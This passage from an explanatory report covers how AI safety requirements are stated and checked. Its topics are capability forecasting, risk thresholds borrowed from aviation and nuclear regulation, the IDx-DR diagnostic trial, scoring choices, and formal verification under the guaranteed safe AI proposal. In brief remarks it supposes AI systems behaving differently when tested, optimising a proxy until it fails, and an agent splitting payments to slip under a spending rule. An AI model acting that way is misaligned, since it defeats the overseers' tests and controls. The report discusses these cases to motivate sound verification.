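where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as computation grows. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems. But some abilities defied extrapolation. On one test of judging past decisions, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Altman's remark is compatible with the accurate forecasts, because a low loss does not reveal which particular tasks a model will be able to do.

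Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they listed many tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then shot up. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the method of scoring. If a task has k steps, and a model gets each one right independently with probability r, it completes the whole task with probability

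rᵏ

A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 32-step task 3% of the time. It succeeds 52% of the time at 98% accuracy per step, and 72% of the time at 99%. A tester who records only complete successes sees a sudden leap, even though accuracy at each step improves smoothly.

This is a good reason to score individual steps, which can reveal progress that is hidden when testers count only complete successes. It offers little reassurance about the danger, because a network break-in does its worst damage when all the steps succeed. Step-by-step scoring also requires testers to know the steps. Nobody had planted a route in Zero Energy, so AISI could not have listed the models' steps in advance. The formula also ignores the fact that real attackers can retry a failed step.

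More recent expectations about cyber abilities were too low. AISI's trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time was doubling about every eight months, or faster, and had passed one hour by mid-2025. At that rate, models would have reached 20-hour tasks in about 2028. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulation that would take a person about 20 hours, in 2 of 10 attempts. The comparison is loose because 2 in 10 is less than half and the simulation differs from the tasks behind the trend. AISI also said its report was not a forecast. Still, the lower success rate alone can't explain such a large difference.

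AISI also misjudged Zero Energy. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". These cases may be unusual, because a forecast that fails dramatically attracts more attention than one that comes true. To learn how large a safety margin to leave, developers would need a record of many forecasts, written before training and scored afterwards. Barnett and Thiergart found no such record in 2024 and warned that developers may have few generations of models left to build one before the models become dangerous.

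## Ways of stating a minimum acceptable property

Even with a good forecast of what an AI system can do, someone must still decide what minimum it has to meet before release. Regulators in older industries have set such minimums in several ways. They can limit the harm a system may cause, require its maker to keep reducing the risk, forbid an outcome, prescribe a process, compare the system with what people already use, or set a score it must reach. Most industries combine two or more of these.

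### Limits on harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" to mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours, where "catastrophic" means that the aircraft can no longer fly and land safely.

The figure comes from a short calculation. The starting point, in the older European guidance *AMJ 25.1309*, was a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. The training company Sassofia (2024) attributes about a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's own systems, which gives one in ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and to divide the allowance equally among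 them:

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each way of failing, so an aircraft with 100 ways of failing, each just within the limit, could have a fatal system failure once every ten million hours. If designers added another 100 such ways of failing, the total risk would double. A limit per unit of use also permits more total harm as use grows.

A limit on harm is useful only if someone can estimate the harm, and even aviation engineers sometimes can't. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability rule because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate how likely they are. The agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Estimates for general-purpose AI are much worse. Koessler and colleagues note that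 there are few past incidents, and that companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence about possible attackers.

### A duty to keep reducing risk

Britain's nuclear industry uses two limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

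Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the life of a plant, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £200,000. The operator must fit the valve if it costs £100,000, and probably also if it costs £300,000, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The operator could refuse if the valve cost £20 million.

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has a similar pair of figures for radiation. The legal limit for anyone outside a site is 1 millisievert a year from that site, and the objective is 0.02 millisieverts. Operators must also keep doses in normal operation as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *The new safety assessment principles*, by the consultancy Risktec, explains that the regulator renamed its upper "limits" as "levels". A plant may exceed a level that isn't fixed by law if it has an extremely robust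 ALARP case.

The duty gives operators a reason to keep improving a plant that already meets the upper limit. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call it vague and say it stifles innovation and encourages harmful caution. An AI developer would also have to estimate how much risk each extra filter removes, which is almost as hard as estimating the risk itself.

### Bans and required processes

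A ban sets the permitted number of failures at zero. Aviation, for example, does not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Engineers check this from the design by assuming that each part fails in turn and tracing the effects. Testers can't do the same for a rule such as "the chatbot must never explain how to make a nerve agent", because they can't list every possible input. They therefore have to turn the ban into a very low failure rate or an amount of effort to break it that the system must withstand.

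A ban is still useful because it requires the developer to fix even one confirmed violation, whatever the system's benefits. But its terms have to be exact. In 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI applications likely to cause "overall harm". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold because it depends entirely on how Google weighs harms against benefits.

A regulator that does not know what number to require can prescribe a process. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of a decision by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out the American rules for software that diagnoses disease from images of the retina. Makers must analyse the hazards, test the software under the expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals and provide training for the people who take the images. The rules do not say how accurate the software must be. An inspector can easily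 check compliance, but a company could comply and still have a poor product.

### Comparisons and marginal risk

A French rule for railways and metros, also described in the European rail standard EN 50126, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The regulator then doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable in the abstract. However, because the rule applies to overall safety, a new system can be less safe in one respect if it is safer in another. A new metro could have fewer collisions but more accidents at the platform edge, which people on the platform might not accept.

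In AI, the usual comparison is marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer it for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than those it creates. They add that the limit should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The main reason to use marginal risk is that a decision about one release can change only the risk that release adds. Suppose the chance of a major attack on a power grid is 1% a year without a new model and 1.1% with it. A limit of 0.5% on total risk would forbid the model, but also a defensive tool that lowered the risk to 0.8%. A limit on marginal risk would allow the tool and count only the added 0.1 percentage points against the model.

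The objection to limiting only the risk each release adds is that the baseline moves. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points to the existing yearly risk, twenty releases could raise it from 1% to 3%. Every developer would have met the limit, but nobody would have decided to accept three times the risk.

The problem is worse when models are substitutes. Suppose two companies have similar models, and releasing either one or both would raise the risk from 1% to 3%. If each company expects the other to go ahead, each can correctly say that its own release makes no difference. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may then behave recklessly partly because they expect their rivals to. They also point out that nobody has settled what the baseline should include. It could be a world without AI, the world with today's models, or the world with rivals' models but not the company's own.

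The objection is correct that a limit on each release does not limit the total, but marginal risk is still the right quantity for judging what one release changes. Regulators could limit the total by fixing the baseline at a date and giving all later releases a shared allowance. Aviation similarly divides one in ten million among 100 failure conditions. American space regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. For AI, a fixed baseline would become harder to estimate every year, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the newer models. An authority would also have to divide the allowance among competing developers.

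### A performance floor: the IDx-DR trial

A performance floor is the lowest acceptable score for a system on a stated task. IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, is a useful example because its makers published the goals, results and statistical plan. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a doctor's practice photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease and so needs a specialist. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image or result.

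*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The trial had goals for both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. A goal for sensitivity alone would be worthless, because a system that flagged everybody would score 100%. Before the trial, the company discussed the goals with the FDA and fixed them at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. An outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the data were final.

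The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. Partway through, the organisers began seeking out patients with high blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease. Expert graders at an independent centre found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 people with usable results.

| | Goal | Level the trial had to rule out | Correct results | Adjusted estimate | 95% confidence interval |
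|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals, and the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity did. But the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true figure is above the 85% goal. The formal test was easier to pass because it only required the results to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The statisticians used the higher goals as the expected performance to calculate how many patients to enrol.

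A system that caught about 82% of cases in the trial would also have passed the formal test. The trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease to show that sensitivity was above 85%, given the same estimate of 87.2%. The FDA nevertheless calls 85% and 82.5% the performance thresholds in its summary. A reader who knows only that "the floor was 85%" cannot tell whether the floor applies to the estimate or to the lowest plausible value.

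A comparison with doctors could have set a much lower minimum. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

### What the floor did not cover

The two scores leave out 33 people whose images the software rejected as too poor, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%, below the 85% goal. If all 33 count as referrals to a specialist, sensitivity rises to 88%, but specificity falls to 86% because people without the disease are referred too. Under the FDA's instructions, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so whether the system meets the goal in practice depends partly on whether clinics do so.

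Another 40 people had no completed expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to rule out 75%.

Conditions of use matter even more. In the trial, the software returned an answer for 96.1% of the people the experts had graded, but staff could retake photographs, and they gave 23.6% of participants drops to widen the pupils. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital without drops or retaking rejected images, and only 63.4% got a result. The German figure doesn't contradict the trial, because the patients were also different and staff sometimes used a camera that the American authorisation does not cover. But it does show that the 96.1% is a poor guide to results in a clinic that works differently.

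The goals also covered only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. The FDA's label warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma. The trial excluded people who reported lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its scores do not apply to them.

Finally, a score depends on how the right answer is decided. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study of a version of IDx-DR. The system's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% when specialists used one grading scale and 68% when they used another. With a pass mark of 85%, it would have passed only under the first scale.

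The first product had to reach a fixed score, but later ones had to compare well with an existing product. The FDA's database *Total Product Life Cycle* lists eye-disease detectors from companies such as AEYE Health and Eyenuk as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. If regulators tolerated a loss of two percentage points in each comparison, performance could fall by ten points over five generations.

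### What a complete requirement contains

"The chatbot should not give dangerous medical advice" is a reasonable aim, but two honest testers could disagree about whether a chatbot meets it. A complete requirement has seven parts, which the table gives for IDx-DR and for an invented chatbot.

| Part | IDx-DR | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Gives no advice likely to cause death or lasting injury if followed |
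| Conditions of use | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy; one camera model | Adults asking in English about their own symptoms; the system as released |
| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity against expert grading | Share of conversations containing such advice, as judged by at least two of three doctors |
| Pass mark | 85% and 82.5% | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence level | 97.5% (one-sided) that the true values are above 75% and 77.5% | 95% |
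| Safety margin | The gaps of 10 and 5 points between the goals and those lower values | Test against 1 in 2,000 |
| What happens on failure | If there is no result, retest or refer the patient | No release; repair the system and test it on new conversations |

The property depends on what counts as dangerous. A definition limited to death and lasting injury leaves out advice that causes a week of needless pain. The definition should include harm by omission, such as telling someone with chest pain to rest and see how they feel tomorrow.

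The conditions of use exclude a parent who asks about a child, but a chatbot that gives the parent an adult dose could kill the child. The developer must either add those conversations to the test, or make the chatbot decline to answer them and test that it does.

The developer has to choose between counting replies and counting conversations. Counting conversations is better here because a patient may not mention the crucial symptom until the fourth message. Requiring all three doctors to agree before counting a failure would make the chatbot look safer even though its replies would be the same.

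The pass mark is the least technical choice. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, a pass mark of one dangerous answer per 1,000 conversations allows ten dangerous answers a day. If one in fifty users who receive such an answer acts on it without asking anyone else, one person will do so every five days on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those people would have done without the chatbot and on how many others it helps.

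The margin allows for differences between the test and real use. Halving the permitted rate roughly covers the average error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts, but some of their errors were far larger, so a cautious developer might want a larger margin.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence, the developer could run 6,000 conversations and allow no failures, or run 12,600 and allow up to two. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass the shorter test only 55% of the time, but the longer one 87% of the time. A developer confident in its system therefore has a reason to choose the longer test, although three doctors would then have to read 12,600 conversations.

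The finished requirement is that no more than two of 12,600 randomly chosen conversations under the stated conditions may contain advice that at least two of three doctors judge likely to cause death or lasting injury. A chatbot could meet this requirement by telling everyone to go to hospital, so the developer needs a second minimum, as with IDx-DR. For example, at least 90% of people with minor complaints must get useful advice without being told to seek emergency care.

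### How the measure decides who passes

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

They scored the same answers in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of single tries that are correct. For consistency, they calculated the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is

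C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83% but a consistency score of only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

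Suppose a regulator had set the pass mark at 90%. The number of models that passed would have depended on the measure.

| What must be correct | Models scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|
| At least one of 16 tries across a family | 18 of 18 |
| A single try at a question | 12 of 18 |
| All four tries at the same question | 9 of 18 |
| All 16 tries across a family | 1 of 18 |

A stricter measure is not always better. The single-try rate is the right number for estimating how many patients will get a bad answer, provided that the questions match real use. These questions don't, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong. Consistency matters more when a company wants to automate a task and repeat it thousands of times without supervision.

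Comparing the two scores also shows how errors are distributed. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. For a medical chatbot, clustering would mean that most patients were safe but a few, with certain symptoms, got a bad answer nearly every time they asked.

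Even the scoring of refusals changes the result. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of tries, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because the questions were harmless. If they had counted them as correct, the model's score on the strictest measure would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%. In a test for dangerous advice, a refusal would usually count as safe, unless the user was describing an emergency.

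### Who sets the level, and on what grounds

Statistics can show whether a system meets a pass mark but not what the mark should be. Even the IDx-DR goals were partly practical. Abràmoff and colleagues say the goals reflected the FDA's requirements and the number of patients expected to enrol in the trial.

Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators in other industries decide how much risk to accept. Some use the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, as a guide. This is a weak guide when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit, as with victims of a biological attack, who, unlike drivers, did not choose the risk.

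Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, perhaps because most regulators seem to copy one another. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

A few regulators weigh harms against benefits. Shipping authorities looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

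Companies currently decide for themselves how much risk to take with their models. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set the acceptable level. Their case is strong because a developer profits from a release while much of the possible harm falls on people who are not its customers. One objection is that a society will never agree on how to value a life or how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices implicitly each time they release a model. A public limit would at least let people see the choice and dispute it.

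A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario such as a biological attack into steps, from the idea to the release of the pathogen, and having different people assess the steps, so no assessor could easily steer the final figure. But small biases in the same direction would still multiply. If each of five assessors halved the true probability of a step, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

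Because risk estimates are unreliable and tests can check capabilities more dependably, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company whose estimate exceeds the risk threshold might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop the release. That is sensible for now, but it weakens one of their arguments for fixing the threshold in advance, because a company that treats the threshold as one consideration among many can still decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

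## Formal specifications and what a proof covers

Checking the medical chatbot's requirement meant that doctors had to read 12,600 conversations, because nobody can check every conversation a patient might have. For some simpler systems, evaluators can cover every case with a proof. They first need a formal specification, which is a requirement written in mathematics, so that a proof can show whether it holds. A common one for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, is

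f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance e of x

Here f is the classifier and x is one input, such as a photograph of a stop sign. An altered photograph x′ is within distance e if no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than e. Researchers call this property local robustness because it concerns only inputs close to x. It does not require the answer to be right, so a classifier that mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake with every altered version within distance e, meets the specification.

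### Proving it by hand

Testers could try only a few thousand of the astronomical number of possible altered photographs. A verifier, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample, works with whole ranges of inputs instead. The simplest method uses interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take.

Take an invented network with one input, x, and two internal units, a and b:

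a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b − 1

The network answers "yes" if y is above zero. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, an operation called a ReLU that many real networks use. At x = 1, a is 2, b is 0 and y is 1, so the answer is "yes". The verifier must prove that the answer stays "yes" for every input within e of 1. To find the lowest possible y, it uses the lowest a and the highest b.

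| Distance e | Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| 0.4, lower half | 0.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 2 | 0 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.4, upper half | 1 to 1.4 | 2 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

For e = 0.2, y is always at least 0.4, which completes the proof. For e = 0.4, the lower bound is negative, but the property may still hold because the bound combines the value of a at x = 0.6 with the value of b at x = 1.4, and no single input produces both. The verifier splits the range at x = 1, where b switches on, and computes a lower bound for each half. Both are positive, so the property holds.

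The property does not hold for e = 0.6, because at x = 0.4, y is −0.2 and the answer is "no". The failures lie at values of x between 0.4 and 0.5, a twelfth of the range, so ten random tests would all miss them 42% of the time.

Splitting makes verification slow. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units can require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Practical verifiers have to rule out most of these cases without examining them.

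### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied such a method to prototype software for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gave the advice with the lowest score.

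Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these could not rule out faults between the tested points. They wrote down ten properties and used their verifier, Reluplex, to search for violations. The table shows seven of the properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
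| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
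| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real fault because the network did not match the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may reasonably rank "clear of conflict" last just after advising a turn. In that case the specification was wrong, which is a failure of validation.

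Reluplex also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. The time a test took depended heavily on the distance from the input. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

These proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, and left that to future work. Avoiding one also depends on the aircraft's sensors and on how both aircraft move. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so even its results about the networks were not strictly guaranteed.

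### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of an annual competition in which organisers posed 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the same ten properties. Three verifiers answered all the questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than four seconds on most. Part of the gain comes from running on graphics processors.

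The field is growing too. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 main sets. The next table gives some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN. A question counts as settled if the verifier either proved the property or found a counterexample.

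| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable, according to a simplified model of its motion | 80 of 80 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its category | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Its plans break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change the answer | 123 of 200 |
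| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Set changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 do not change the answer | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify, because difficulty also depends on the property and on the operations inside the network. A property that involves changing only one pixel is easier to check because most of the network's units stay in the same state. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and were right on about 60% of ordinary images. A leading language model has more than a million times as many parameters as they did. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer test, had removed the easiest questions.

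The text classifiers come closest to the medical chatbot, because one of their two tasks concerns harmful medical advice and such a classifier could act as a filter on a larger system. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The specification defines a box around the numbers for a sentence and its known rewordings, and requires the classifier to put every point in the box in the same category. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample may not match any sentence a person could write. A proof also covers fewer real conversations than "every point in the box" suggests, because a patient may choose a rewording that falls outside the box.

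Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. The competition included image classifiers that developers had trained for provable robustness. One classified 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove its answer robust for 66%. When its developers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

Verifiers themselves have bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. They penalised the fourth-placed verifier 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner once. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner did. But that test could hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had already removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample. ACT received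 penalties in other tests. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A verifier that looks only at a network can prove statements about its outputs. Regulators care more about outcomes, such as whether aircraft collide. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out how a proof might cover outcomes too. Their proposal has three parts:

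- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that shows how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move, how wrong the sensors can be and how quickly an aircraft responds to advice. The specification might limit collisions to one per billion flight-hours. The verifier would have to prove that the networks keep collisions within that limit under the conditions the world model describes.

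Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure in place of an absolute guarantee. They rank methods of verification from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at 2 and automated red-teaming at 4. They think that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers know how much of the range of possible inputs they have not yet covered.

Their argument for the approach has four steps:

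1. An AI system that could cause catastrophic harm should meet a quantitative safety standard at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.
2. Testing alone cannot show that it does, because conditions change, attackers find inputs that testers missed, and a system may behave differently when tested.
3. A proof could show it, given an accurate enough world model and an adequate specification.
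4. People can produce the model, the specification and the proof for systems that matter, without making those systems uncompetitive.

The limits of testing described in earlier sections support the second step. Most critics attack the fourth.

### Whether it could work

Harm is hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail when a capable system optimises for it.

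One of their replies is to specify the safety of the whole system rather than of each part. Engineers can require that a car does not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This works for cars because a collision is a physical event, but it helps much less with a chatbot, whose harm depends on what a reader does with the words. They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for. That is true, but a developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings can tolerate a rough measure and test the result, whereas a proof built on that measure would guarantee the wrong thing.

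The world model may be wrong as well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them where others can challenge them. They would also include the model's own uncertainty in the calculation. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most q at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

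(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Someone also has to establish q. Doing that by observation takes about three million steps without an error, by the rule of three, so part of the problem of testing remains.

The difficulty is greatest where the science is incomplete. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might be unable to inspect a model inside such an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to model human behaviour both accurately and clearly, and suggest proving safety for a set of possible human responses.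 If that set included everything a patient might do, hardly any medical advice could be proved safe.

Proofs also have to be practical for large systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of the work, and expect the effort to fall once developers have specifications they can reuse. A better reply to the problem of size is that developers don't have to verify the large network itself. If a language model writes a program to control a pump, the verifier can check that program and ignore how the model produced it. This avoids the problem wherever the output is as definite as a program. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software built by AI, but does not think it can substitute for work on AI safety or compete with generally capable AI.

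Finally, physical machines do not always match their descriptions. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building upwards from simple sensors and chips, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. Someone would still have to confirm that the factory built what the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a system in use and switching to a simpler backup when observations contradict the world model, which protects against errors the monitor can notice in time.

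### The British programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, later took over. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

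The programme has since changed course. In an interview (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said ARIA had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because he had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities it was meant to develop. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) describes the current plan. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

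According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects are sharing £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. The targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The projects will provide good evidence about verified software but much less about whether anyone can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose AI, because they avoid most of the hard questions about defining harm and modelling people.

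### When proofs become cheap

Verified software had a good record before AI could help much. Ammann cites seL4, the small core of an operating system. It and other verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the work needed to write the proofs, which increased steeply with the size of the software.

In 2026, AI systems began to write machine-checked proofs in large numbers, especially in mathematics. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two people had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track with no penalties, while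 the winner settled 3,164.

The amount of software that needs checking is also growing. Ammann describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit unaided, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If people have to read all such code, they will soon fall behind. With a proof, they can read the specification instead, which may be much shorter.

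The specification also has to be right. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to spend no more than £100 in total without approval, and writes the rule "no unapproved payment may exceed £100". An AI could prove that the payment software obeys this rule. The agent could still make fifty unapproved payments of £99, and the proof would be valid.

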